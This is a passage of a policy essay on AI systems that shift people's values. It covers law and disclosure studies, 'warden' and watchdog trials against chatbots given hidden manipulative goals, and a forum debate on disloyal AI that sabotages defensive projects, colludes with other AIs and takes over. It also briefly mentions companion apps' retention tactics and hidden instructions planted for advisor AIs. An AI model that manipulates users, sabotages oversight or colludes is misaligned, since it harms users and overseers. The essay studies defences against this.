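Some laws avoid defining manipulation by regulating a type of product or a group of users. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and they must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. None of this would have helped the woman much, because she is an adult who knows the chatbot is software, and the law does not address whether its warmth depends on whom she is talking about.

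China's rules on services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 came closer to addressing value manipulation than the Californian law does. It would have barred providers from making psychological control or dependence a design goal and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

The moderately persuasive companion in *Risks from AI persuasion* needs months of regular contact to have its effect, so time limits would reduce its influence whatever technique it uses. No official would have to decide which replies were manipulative. But a reminder is much weaker than a cap, and a cap would take company away from lonely adults who have reason to want it. Barnes imagines a future in which people discuss banning the emotional guilt-tripping that keeps users engaged, without any enforceable ban following.

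The case for limits is strongest for children. The European Commission warns that persuasive content can shape children's values and beliefs in harmful ways, and that a system that simulates human emotions can exploit their tendency to become attached. Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It still requires significant harm, but a regulator does not have to show that the system impaired the victim's ability to make an informed decision. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this article because anyone can be lonely, though a company that exploits it may still break the general ban. Age limits also restrict freedom less than a ban for everyone would, since the child can use the product later. But they only delay the exposure, and they would not have protected the woman, who was an adult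 throughout.

In elections, the EU relies mainly on transparency. Its regulation on political advertising requires advertisers to identify political ads, name the sponsor, and explain the logic of any targeting that uses personal data. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) point out in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that the regulation does not govern chatbots. They asked whether similar disclosures would make a chatbot less persuasive.

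### Whether disclosure helps

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have imposed similar duties, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, but neither passed. A label costs little to add and doesn't ban anything, so it would be close to an ideal defense against value manipulation if it also made people harder to manipulate.

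*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers had picked policies on which few people held firm views. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

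The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support rose about as much among participants who saw the AI label as among those who saw no label. The difference was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label might have had a small effect but not a large one. About 95% of those who saw the label accepted it, so the result was not due to people missing or disbelieving it. Older participants reacted somewhat worse to a message labeled as AI-written than to one labeled as human-written. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a logical, fact-based message may be credible whoever wrote it, and that the label might do more to weaken a message written in a more personal style.

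Other results on AI labels vary. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-generated, and other work in which the label made little difference because the messages matched the reader's personality. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels make content seem less accurate but have limited effects beyond that, so people can evidently think less of a source and still move toward its conclusion.

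A chatbot that answers back is closer to the woman's situation than a single message is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to one in late July 2026. They chose 60 policy issues on which an earlier study had found people fairly easy to persuade, and assigned one to each participant. The chatbot argued for a set position using facts and evidence, under instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade. It behaved the same way with everyone, and only the disclosure on the participants' screens differed:

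| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A prominent notice that they were talking to an AI | 13.1 |
| The same notice, plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and its instructions | 6.3 |

The AI notice made no meaningful difference, probably because it gave participants no new information. In every group, 98 to 99% knew they had talked to a chatbot, and nearly a third of those who saw no notice falsely remembered one. Disclosing the aim and the instructions cut the effect by about half. Participants who read them argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they did not leave earlier and wrote slightly more messages than the group without a disclosure.

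This is encouraging, but half the effect remained even though people had just read that the chatbot would try to persuade them and hide the attempt. The warning may also become less effective with repetition. The experiment measured opinions about policies after one short conversation, whereas the woman would see the same notice every evening for a year.

Such a disclosure is also little help if nobody intended the manipulation, because it can only report instructions that exist. If the chatbot's coolness toward outsiders emerged in training, the company could publish every instruction truthfully and the woman would learn nothing useful. She would need test results showing how the chatbot behaves when people talk about different groups. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that a dishonest company can misstate its purpose, so they want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

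### What developers have promised

Developers can act earlier than legislators and see much more of what their systems do. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It left the matter to its rules on model behavior and its usage policies, which restricted political campaigning and lobbying.

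Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses manipulation more directly. It allows Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence and giving sound arguments, and to appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It treats any influence Claude would not want to disclose as a warning sign.

For slow changes in values, a rule about everyday conduct looks more useful than a threshold for severe harm. No single user of the companion chatbot suffers severe harm, and a test built around high-stakes settings could easily miss a lonely user's evening conversation about neighbors. A conduct rule covers that conversation, but it works only if training produces the conduct. Training on user approval works against that conduct, which is why Barnes wants developers to avoid it.

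El-Sayed and colleagues discuss several ways to enforce such rules. Testers can try to provoke manipulation before release, and a second model can classify replies as manipulative or not. To catch the woman's chatbot, a classifier would have to compare replies across many conversations. A developer has the data to do this, but a user or an outside critic usually does not.

Companies can also easily withdraw voluntary limits. OpenAI needed no one's permission to stop tracking persuasion, and a company whose competitors profit from engaging AI companions has a reason to loosen its rules. Barnes suggests that laboratories open their systems to outside audits. Audits would reveal when a company broke a commitment, but the company could still withdraw the commitment.

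### What the limits cost

A broad limit on persuasive AI would give up some benefits, because much persuasion is useful and people often ask for it. El-Sayed and colleagues note the demand for persuasive techniques in weight management and in learning new skills. AI systems have also talked people out of conspiracy theories. In one experiment in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, GPT-3 wrote highly effective messages in favor of vaccination, though participants liked them less when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a health authority.

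Even the disclosure that worked does not separate good persuasion from bad. The British chatbot argued with facts and evidence, so while some participants who discounted its claims may have resisted a concealed campaign, others may have dismissed good reasons to change their minds. The results do not distinguish between these reactions. Participants also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly, so an honest health agency might lose trust by disclosing its purpose. Some extra suspicion may be reasonable, though, because systems trained to persuade often become less accurate.

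Limits on chatbots may also conflict with free speech protections, especially in the United States. Courts there are very reluctant to let a legislature restrict speech because of the opinion it expresses. It is less clear whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that the output of the companion app Character.AI was speech. A law that penalizes covert conditioning, whatever opinion it promotes, has a better chance of surviving a court challenge than one that bars chatbots from promoting particular values.

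Governments face looser limits than companies. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for national security. Each member state decides whether its own public authorities can be fined, and the maximum fine for EU institutions is €1.5 million, compared with €35 million or more for a company, according to the European Commission. The problem is sharper in China, where 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold the "core socialist values". A Chinese AI companion must therefore promote an official set of values while avoiding psychological control of its users. Barnes expects some pressure of this kind in democracies too, where governments might require assistants to tell people which sources to trust. A state could claim to be protecting people from manipulation while removing every persuader except itself, which would go a long way toward locking in its values.

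### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, remove the developer's safeguards, and train it to persuade, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

The AI Act exempts much free and open-source AI from its requirements, but not from its bans on prohibited practices. A company that builds a manipulative companion on downloaded weights breaks the ban just as it would with its own model. The people responsible are hard to find, however, when they operate covertly or from another country.

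How long a limit at the leading laboratories can delay public access to more persuasive AI therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months, based on an index that combines many capability tests. If the leading companies all refused to release models above some level of persuasive ability, but developers of open models did not join them, the refusal might keep such models from the public for only a few months. Even if the true lag were a year, legislators would struggle to keep up. The AI Act's duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI took effect two years after the Act entered into force.

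The estimate concerns general ability, and the gap may be different for persuasion. Open models could be further behind in long, emotionally convincing conversation, or someone could close the gap quickly by training one specifically for this. Besides a model, the company behind the woman's chatbot needs customers, payments and usually a place in an app store, and a regulator can restrict its access to all of these, whichever model it uses. Limits on deployment can therefore still work against businesses that sell openly to the public long after the underlying technology has spread.

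These limits do much less against a foreign intelligence service that runs thousands of friendly accounts under false names. Such an operator will not disclose its purpose, and it has no app for a regulator to withdraw. Against such an attacker, a limit at the leading laboratories mostly gives defenders more time. *Risks from AI persuasion* proposes using that time to get people to rely on trustworthy AI assistants and filters before powerful persuasion arrives, because those systems may be able to protect them from it afterwards.

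## Personal AI advisors as shields

A personal AI advisor acts for one user and helps her filter, check or answer attempts to influence her. It can protect her even when laws don't. A foreign intelligence service that ignores disclosure laws still has to get its messages past the advisor, and so does a companion app that obeys the law and still changes its users' values. But the advisor would itself be a persuasive AI system with detailed knowledge of the user's private life, so a bad one could do more damage than the chatbot it guards against.

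### Buterin's proposal

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes such advisors in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the pessimistic ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, a company called OpenBrain wrongly trusts its superhuman AI, and humanity dies as a result. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defenses roughly where they are today. He also worries that the AI could persuade enough people that they need no defenses and that anyone who builds them is a criminal.

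He suggests two protections. One is an information ecosystem with many separate sources, and he welcomes the internet's recent fragmentation for that reason. The other is an AI that runs on the user's own device and is "explicitly loyal" to that user. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an analyzer only slightly less intelligent than the persuader.

Buterin asserts, without arguing for it at length, that an analyzer slightly weaker than the persuader would still help. This is plausibly true because showing the user how the persuader is trying to change her mind is easier than changing it without her noticing how. Similarly, someone who can't perform a magic trick can still spoil it by telling the audience to watch the other hand. Having many sources also helps, because an analyzer that can consult only sources the persuader controls has nothing independent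 to compare the persuader's messages with.

Buterin's working example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone and checks web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. These checks usually have a factual answer, so they would not have caught the woman's companion chatbot, whose stories were all true. Buterin thinks such tools could become much more personal and powerful, and he sees scam protection as a natural market for testing them. He calls his arguments speculative and says they become more compelling the later superhuman AI arrives.

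### Tools for choices people later endorse

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), which it describes as a rough research note, comes closer to protecting values. It outlines five tools meant to help people act in ways they would still endorse later:

- A recommender system chooses what to show the user partly by asking her, days afterwards, which items were worth her time.
- A learning system builds a course around the gaps in her knowledge.
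- A briefing tool prepares her for a decision by setting out who has a stake in it, what each of them wants, and several ways of framing the main tradeoff.
- A reflection coach mostly listens, asks questions, pushes back where that would help, and tries to separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want.
- A "guardian angel" watches her email, chats and documents for signs that she is about to do something she will regret.

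The guardian angel is the advisor most like a shield. Depending on how serious a problem looks, it may do nothing, show a faint visual cue, ask a gentle question, give an explicit warning with its reasons or, if the user has chosen this option, alert someone they trust. It also looks for signs that the user is tired, hurried or upset, since these are bad times to make decisions. Forethought suggests starting with something modest, such as an email plugin that proposes a cooling-off period before the user sends an angry message.

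Requiring that users later endorse their decisions is a demanding standard, but it protects only the users. Forethought accepts that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world, so a tool can meet this standard even if its user's decisions neglect other people, such as children who need malaria treatment. Similar tools could also constrain or manipulate their users, and Forethought calls these "fallen angels".

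*Guardian Angels*, a 2026 proposal by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes a more radical design in which each person has a language model that tries to emulate their values and preferences, partly as a defense against more powerful models. If the woman's model had learned her values in January and then stopped learning, it would treat any later change in them as a mistake. A model that kept learning from her would have absorbed the chatbot's influence by December, just as she did.

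### A year with an advisor

Suppose the woman had installed an advisor in January, before she began spending her evenings with the chatbot, and had let it read her messages, her bank payments and the companion app.

On most evenings the advisor would only screen her messages. It would block what she has asked it to block, such as fraudulent links, but it would let arguments through because many of them are honest. The chatbot's replies would all pass this screen, since each is harmless on its own, so the advisor would also have to keep a running record of them. By April, the record might contain 30 stories about outsiders. The outsider lets somebody down in 27 of them, and 22 of the 30 arrived on evenings when she had mentioned feeling lonely.

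The advisor could then tell her that the chatbot chooses one-sided stories and tells them when she is low, and show her the dates. The chatbot's flat tone about foreigners is harder to confirm from her conversations, because they never put a neighbor and a foreigner in the same situation. But the advisor could open a new account and test the chatbot as an outside researcher would, by sending it pairs of messages that differ only in whom they are about.

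She could recognize the chatbot's technique and still not know whether its conclusion is wrong, so the advisor would also supply what the chatbot left out. It could find true stories of outsiders who kept their word and of neighbors who did not, and evidence of what her donations had paid for. It could then make the best case for helping strangers. An advisor that argued only for the donation would be a second persuader competing with the chatbot, so it could also, if she wanted, make the best honest case for putting her own town first.

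The advisor next compares what she types with her earlier statements. In January she wrote to her sister that pictures of a flood had kept her awake, but in October she types that strangers are not her concern. The advisor could show her both messages and ask what happened in between. It does not know which one reflects better values, so it should ask the same question of someone who had come to care about more people. If she answers that her mother is ill and she needs the money at home, nobody has manipulated her, and the advisor should drop the subject.

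Finally, the advisor could ask her to wait before acting, and to wait longer when a choice is harder to undo. Cancelling a monthly donation is easy to reverse, so a day's pause and one question would be enough. If she were about to sign her savings over irreversibly to a local group, the advisor could suggest a month away from the chatbot first. That month would give her some of the time to think without pressure that reflective endorsement requires. She must be able to refuse, because an advisor that could impose the delay would have taken control of her decisions.

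These steps assume that somebody has built an advisor that is competent and on her side.

### Whether anyone could build one in time

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong and objected to this assumption. In the pessimistic ending of Kokotajlo's scenario, humanity never learns how to make AI systems loyal to anyone, though OpenBrain mistakenly thinks it has solved the problem. Academics or a minor company might find a solution in 2028, but by then OpenBrain's AI could sabotage them, for instance through regulation. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own scenario and predicted that Buterin would get stuck at the point where someone has to build and deploy the analyzers.

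The alignment researcher Abram Demski added that in this scenario AI systems would produce all the defensive technology, and the best of these systems would be allied with one another. If an honest analyzer would hinder them, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor one. He thought that having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

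Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably be fatal, pointed to existing cases of what is often called AI-induced psychosis, in which people develop or deepen delusions during long conversations with chatbots. If defensive AI tends to keep ahead of harmful AI, he asked, where was the AI that could talk people out of these delusions, and why had nobody built it beforehand?

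Several people in the discussion were more hopeful. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, suggested that it may matter more whether people can test an AI system's loyalty by 2028 than whether they can build a loyal one. To stay hidden, disloyal systems would have to keep people from discovering a reliable test, which could seriously constrain systems only somewhat smarter than humans. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued that sabotage carries a risk of discovery. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence of disloyalty and could train against it. He admitted that the company probably would not go to this much trouble.

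Kokotajlo replied that an AI could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and that people would not agree that this neglect proved anything. Lukas Finnveden countered that pressure from nearly everyone in a company differs from complaints by a few people outside it. Kokotajlo agreed that a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI would be in a different situation from the one he had imagined.

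Davidson also asked why disloyal AI systems would ally only with one another, when one of them could inform on the rest for a reward. People can make such an offer believable through legal institutions, whereas an AI that plans to break the law and seize power gives its partners reason to doubt its promises. Finnveden favored offering such deals but did not think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He said that beyond some level of AI capability, people would probably be unable to judge arguments about which systems were disloyal. A user whose two advisors accused each other of manipulation would have the same problem.

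Buterin concedes that getting everyone to use an advisor in a short time would be very difficult. He suggests that this may not be necessary, because if everything important happens within one election cycle, it matters most to protect the people who make the decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and programmers at some companies. Many of the decision-makers he knows already consult several AI systems. Kokotajlo answered that the United States would have no suitable advisor to give them. In his scenario, no rival company has AI that is both nearly as capable as OpenBrain's and trustworthy, and American leaders would rightly distrust a Chinese one.

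Even if Buterin is right about this, protecting decision-makers would do little for the woman. It could prevent a superhuman AI from talking a government into surrendering control or locking in a set of values, but it would not stop companion apps from changing what millions of voters care about. Elected politicians eventually respond to those voters.

These objections are strongest when one project is far ahead and has already lost control of its AI. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, although he doubted that any of their systems would be trustworthy. An advisor that guards against an ordinary company's chatbot does not have to outwit a superintelligence or be perfectly loyal. Yudkowsky's complaint about timing still applies in this case, because controlled trials of assistants that guard people during chatbot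 conversations seem to have begun only in 2026, long after companion apps had attracted millions of users.

### What the trials found

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), the trial closest to Buterin's proposal, pitted a weaker AI against a stronger one. In it, 120 people made four decisions with an AI's help: which candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to pitch to a board, and how much access to give a coding agent. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker fee. Half the conditions added a "warden", an older and weaker model that read the conversation and could send the user private advice. It could not block anything or see the other model's private reasoning.

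*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a cartoon dog that sat beside the chat and barked when a classifier detected manipulation. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, favored certain brands or slipped in unrequested suggestions. Some saw warnings they could dismiss, some had to write a reply to each warning, and others only got a lesson beforehand. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) gave 488 people a chatbot that secretly pushed harmful advice. For about half of them, the screen tagged manipulative replies, highlighted the phrase responsible, and named the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

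To be worth using, a personal AI advisor should work better than a short written warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning on 3,208 Americans. They read a paragraph explaining that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present one side of an issue, then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their political views.

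| Trial | Outcome | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Decisions that matched the AI's hidden goal | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues, dismissible warnings | Manipulative recommendations that people followed | 71.7% | 53.7% |
| Smith and colleagues | Shift toward the AI's hidden goal, in points out of 100 | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Orchinik and Rand, written warning only | Shift toward the AI's position, in points out of 100 | 8.4 | About half as much |

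The trials used different tasks and measures, so their percentages can't be used to rank the tools. But a one-paragraph warning that costs almost nothing had about the same proportional effect as a live warden, and it did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. An advisor may therefore be most useful where a general warning wears off or is too general to help the user know what to look for. None of these studies followed people over time, so they do not show when a warning wears off.

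The strongest result comes from Smith and colleagues, but their tool did not have to detect manipulation from the conversation. It had access to the manipulator's own plan, which named the tactic before each reply, and no real advisor would have that. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. The result therefore shows that accurate disclosure protects people, but leaves open whether an advisor could provide it. The woman's chatbot would be an even harder case, because a tendency that emerged in training might not appear in any plan.

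The warden's other weakness is false alarms. When the AI was honest, the warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the decision the AI properly recommended. If rejecting good advice is as bad as accepting manipulation, the warden does more good than harm only when at least a fifth of all conversations are manipulative, because it prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 manipulative conversations and causes 8.6 in every 100 honest ones. The real threshold is probably lower, since some of the supposed losses were harmless, as when people offered the coding agent a single file instead of a whole folder. But probably fewer than one in five of most people's conversations with AI are manipulative, so an advisor that is always on would have to be considerably more accurate than the warden.

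The dog had a similar problem. With dismissible warnings, it barked at about four of the 18 replies per participant in which the researchers had planted nothing, and it missed about one of the ten planted ones. So nearly a third of its alarms were probably false. Scam detection has done better. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a study of an assistant for scam calls, reports a false positive rate of 0.02 after training on the task, compared with 0.24 for commercial models. But the participants knew in advance that a call might be fraudulent, and phone scams tend to follow a recognizable script, while there is no comparable script for gradually making someone care less about foreigners.

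Requiring users to reply to each warning in writing lowered compliance to 63.0%, which was not a statistically significant improvement on no protection. The dismissible warnings did work: in one of the choices, 13% of people who got them picked a hotel that was worse rated and more expensive, compared with 50% of the unprotected group. But people who saw these warnings were no more likely to flag manipulative messages or to report afterwards that there had been any. Such warnings protect travelers well but are less reassuring for values, because an advisor that changes choices without making people more aware of manipulation might be able to push them in any direction.

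The warden may have done something like this. In the investment task, it sometimes treated an honest AI's focus on the highest expected return as suspect, and it strengthened some users' existing wish to avoid the worst outcome. How much risk to accept for a better average return is partly a question of values, and the warden was influencing how users answered it.

These trials measured decisions, beliefs and political attitudes around a single session, and none measured whether an advisor protects people's values. Orchinik and Rand came closest, because one of the 15 topics in their second experiment was whether the country needs more emphasis on traditional family ties.

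In another experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants faced the same kind of choice as the woman. They entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed how much they chose to give. So a conversation with an honest AI can leave people free to follow their existing values, but it may do little for someone whose values a chatbot has already changed.

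### How an advisor could be turned

An advisor that reads everything its users write and has their trust is an attractive target. People who used the warden rated it 3.9 out of 5 for trust on average, after one session and several false alarms.

An advisor can become sycophantic without an attacker. If the company that makes it trains it on users' approval, the advisor will learn that the woman dislikes questions about the chatbot and stop asking them. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, an essay in favor of AI advisors, Ben Goldhaber lists sycophancy first among his doubts, warning that advisors might entrench what each person already believes with convincing but unwise arguments. Such advisors could make a population very hard to manipulate, but also just as hard to persuade with good arguments.

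The provider may also have interests of its own. Goldhaber expects AI companies to want advisors that play down the dangers of AI, and many groups to claim falsely that their systems are truthful. A provider would not need great skill to exploit its position. Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people an AI agent to help with financial and emotional decisions. Agents given only a hidden objective could sway people as effectively as agents equipped with established psychological tactics. People may not notice that they are being influenced. In a shopping experiment cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, fewer than one in four participants realized that the AI was steering them toward sponsored products.

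Companies that sell companionship deserve this trust less than most. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes to the six most-downloaded companion apps and found recurring emotional tactics for keeping people in the conversation. If the woman's chatbot came with a free "wellbeing guardian" from the same company, the company would have a commercial reason to make the guardian approve of the evenings she spends with the chatbot.

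An outside attacker could target the advisor through the material it reads. A web page might contain hidden instructions to ignore whatever follows, or an argument designed to convince an AI rather than a person. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that other models' messages can sway language models. Telling the models to check each message's logic and evidence, and to look for unsupported claims, made them clearly more resistant. This helps against bad arguments, but it would not help much against the companion chatbot's true stories. Scammers can also adapt. *One Size Fits All?* (2025), a paper on phone scams, describes earlier research that altered scam messages to make language models misclassify them.

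Advisors that rewrite messages can also remove legitimate parts of an argument. In *Proactive Defense* (2025), one AI lists the fallacies in a text and another rewrites the text to remove them while keeping the information. If the first AI mistakes an honest appeal to sympathy for a trick, the reader gets a weaker version of a good argument and may never see the original. If the advisor instead adds a note beside the original message, the reader can still disagree with the note.

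Even a faithful advisor could slowly weaken its user's judgment. Goldhaber worries about a slippery slope that ends with people giving up their decisions, and Forethought prefers tools that inform people over tools that decide for them. If the advisor also compares the woman's present statements with past ones and asks her to explain herself every time she departs from what she thought in January, it becomes easier for her not to change. With enough users, such questions could keep a society's values fairly stable, even though nobody decided to lock them in.

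### Keeping an advisor loyal

Buterin wants the advisor to run on the user's own device. The provider could then not read her diary, quietly alter the model or withdraw it. But running the model locally protects her only from later interference and does not remove biases in favor of whoever trained it. Buterin's *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026) warns readers against copying his tools and assuming they are secure.

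A local model will also usually be weaker than the one it guards against, but the trial results are fairly encouraging. In simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, which used language models in place of human users, even wardens much less capable than the manipulator cut its success rate by an average of 21 percentage points. The choice of model matters, though, because the nine models Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested, all of which anyone can download, ranged from 40% to 92% in accuracy at spotting the planted manipulation. They ran the best one on their own server, partly because many participants' computers might have struggled with it.

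Consulting several advisors from different developers would make it harder for any one provider to capture the user. If two advisors find nothing wrong with the malaria charity and a third keeps bringing up its failings, the woman has a reason to look into the third. Demski's point limits this remedy. Advisors that learned from similar data may share blind spots, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The user also has to know what to do when the advisors disagree.

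People are not good at telling when an AI's advice is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in about 30% of trials, and the AI had been right in roughly two-thirds of those. Random overrides would have been wrong three-quarters of the time, so participants' judgment was only slightly better than chance. Showing them more about the advice, including whether its parts agreed, changed how often they followed it but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

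Independent audits would spare users some of this work. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, a later essay by Goldhaber, proposes tests of whether an AI has the reasoning habits people would want in a trusted advisor. To test how an advisor handles value manipulation, an auditor could write two chat logs in which a chatbot uses the same tricks, first to make a user care less about foreigners and then to make her care more. A fair advisor should flag both equally, but not a third log in which someone changes her mind after an open argument. Auditors could repeat the test with chatbots made by the advisor's own provider. No such test would prove that an advisor is wise, and Goldhaber concedes that good advice may be too hard to verify.

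The last remedy is a legal duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. It could bar an advisor's provider from taking money from companies whose products the advisor assesses, and let users sue over a breach. Goldhaber compares a good advisor to a doctor, who serves a patient's health even when this conflicts with the patient's preferences, and who also has duties to the public. The comparison works less well for values, because doctors broadly agree about what health is, but no profession can say how much the woman ought to care about strangers.

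A duty of loyalty therefore has to specify whether the advisor serves the woman's January values or her December ones. A lawyer normally follows the client's current instructions, and an advisor that did the same would serve her December values and leave the manipulation in place. Tying the advisor to her January values would protect the donation by locking those values in. It might be better for her January instructions to cover only procedure. The advisor would show her any large change in what she cares about, tell her what seems to have caused it, and then accept her decision. She could cancel these instructions at any time, but the cancellation would take effect only after a month, so the chatbot could not remove the advisor by persuading her in a single evening.

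All of this depends on her having an advisor. Forethought expects that many people will not care enough to look for one, and that some of those who would benefit most from a reflection coach will be among the least likely to use one, because their beliefs are already fixed. By December the woman is content and would probably decline an advisor. Phone makers could include one by default. This would reach her in time, but it would also give a few companies a role in almost everyone's private thinking.

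An advisor also depends on what other people publish. It could balance the chatbot's stories about treacherous outsiders only if someone had reported the other stories honestly and the advisor could tell those reports from fabricated ones.

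## Protecting the shared information environment

An advisor can check the messages that reach one user, but people also take many of their values from those around them. Suppose the woman's advisor had shown her the chatbot's tricks in April, while half her town went on using the same chatbot without protection. By December her neighbors would talk about strangers as the chatbot does, and her church might have dropped its overseas collection. These people would be telling her what they now honestly think, not manipulating her, and an advisor that blocked them would cut her off from her own town.

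This is the main reason to protect a whole society's information instead of equipping its members one at a time. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, call this goal epistemic security, which they define as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to how it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. They held workshops on invented but plausible crises, and several of the problems they describe affect people's values as well as their factual beliefs. They note that competition for attention rewards attention-grabbing material over accurate material, and that insular communities with a strong in-group identity reject whatever challenges their views.

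Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, imagines a lunchtime in London when queues form at cash machines while false reports and deepfakes about failing banks spread online. A customer who knows the reports are false still has reason to join the queue, because her good judgment won't protect her if enough other people believe the reports and her bank may run out of cash. Values depend on other people in a similar way, since it is harder to keep caring about strangers in a town where nobody else does.

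However, the definition covers only reliable information. A society could fully meet it and still have someone change what its members care about, so each measure needs checking against both unreliable information and manipulation of values.

### Checking files, accounts and claims

A provenance record is a cryptographically signed history attached to a photo, video or recording. It shows which camera or program made the file and how it was edited, and the signature stops matching if anyone alters the file without updating the record. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *AI and the Future of Knowledge*, an account of a public discussion, presents such records as a way to slow the decay of information. They detect tampering and false origins but not a misleading caption on a real photo, and a missing record proves little as long as most honest photos lack one.

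Proof of personhood ties an account to a living person, for instance through an identity document, a face scan or a cryptographic credential. It detects fake people regardless of what they post. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026) describes stronger proof of identity as one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive, but also lists its weaknesses. Millions of people online have no identification, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents need anonymity to speak safely. Platforms could therefore let people verify themselves once and then post anonymously, and could recheck them from time to time. A symbolic subscription fee would also deter some operators, but at $1 a month, 5,000 fake accounts would cost only $60,000 a year, which an intelligence service can easily afford.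 An operator can also pay real people to post what an AI writes for them.

One of the tools Forethought has sketched, a rhetoric highlighter, would split a text into explicit and implied claims, compare them with the works the text cites, and look for tricks such as insinuation, selective quotation and emotionally loaded language. It would underline the worst passages and add a one-line explanation. Forethought roughly estimates that analyzing an hour's worth of reading might take 3 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a language model processes) and cost at least $1, perhaps hundreds. Few people would pay this for everything they read, but a publisher or platform could annotate a popular article once for all its readers.

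Forethought's reliability tracker would rate public figures instead of texts. It would collect a person's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and score each kind separately. The scores would reflect whether the claims agree with primary sources, whether the predictions came true, and whether the person kept the promises. A reader could then learn that a politician is accurate about crime figures but regularly overpromises.

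Forethought expects these tools to help mostly by deterring lies. If people know that a lie will make them look bad, they have less reason to tell it, and honesty could become the norm even among people who never use the tools. Crowd-written notes already correct misleading posts publicly and on a large scale, so they partly test this idea.

### Notes that opposing sides find helpful

On X (formerly Twitter), volunteers can write a short note that adds context to a misleading post. Other volunteers rate how helpful the note is, and the public sees it only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) reports that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have adopted or tested similar systems.

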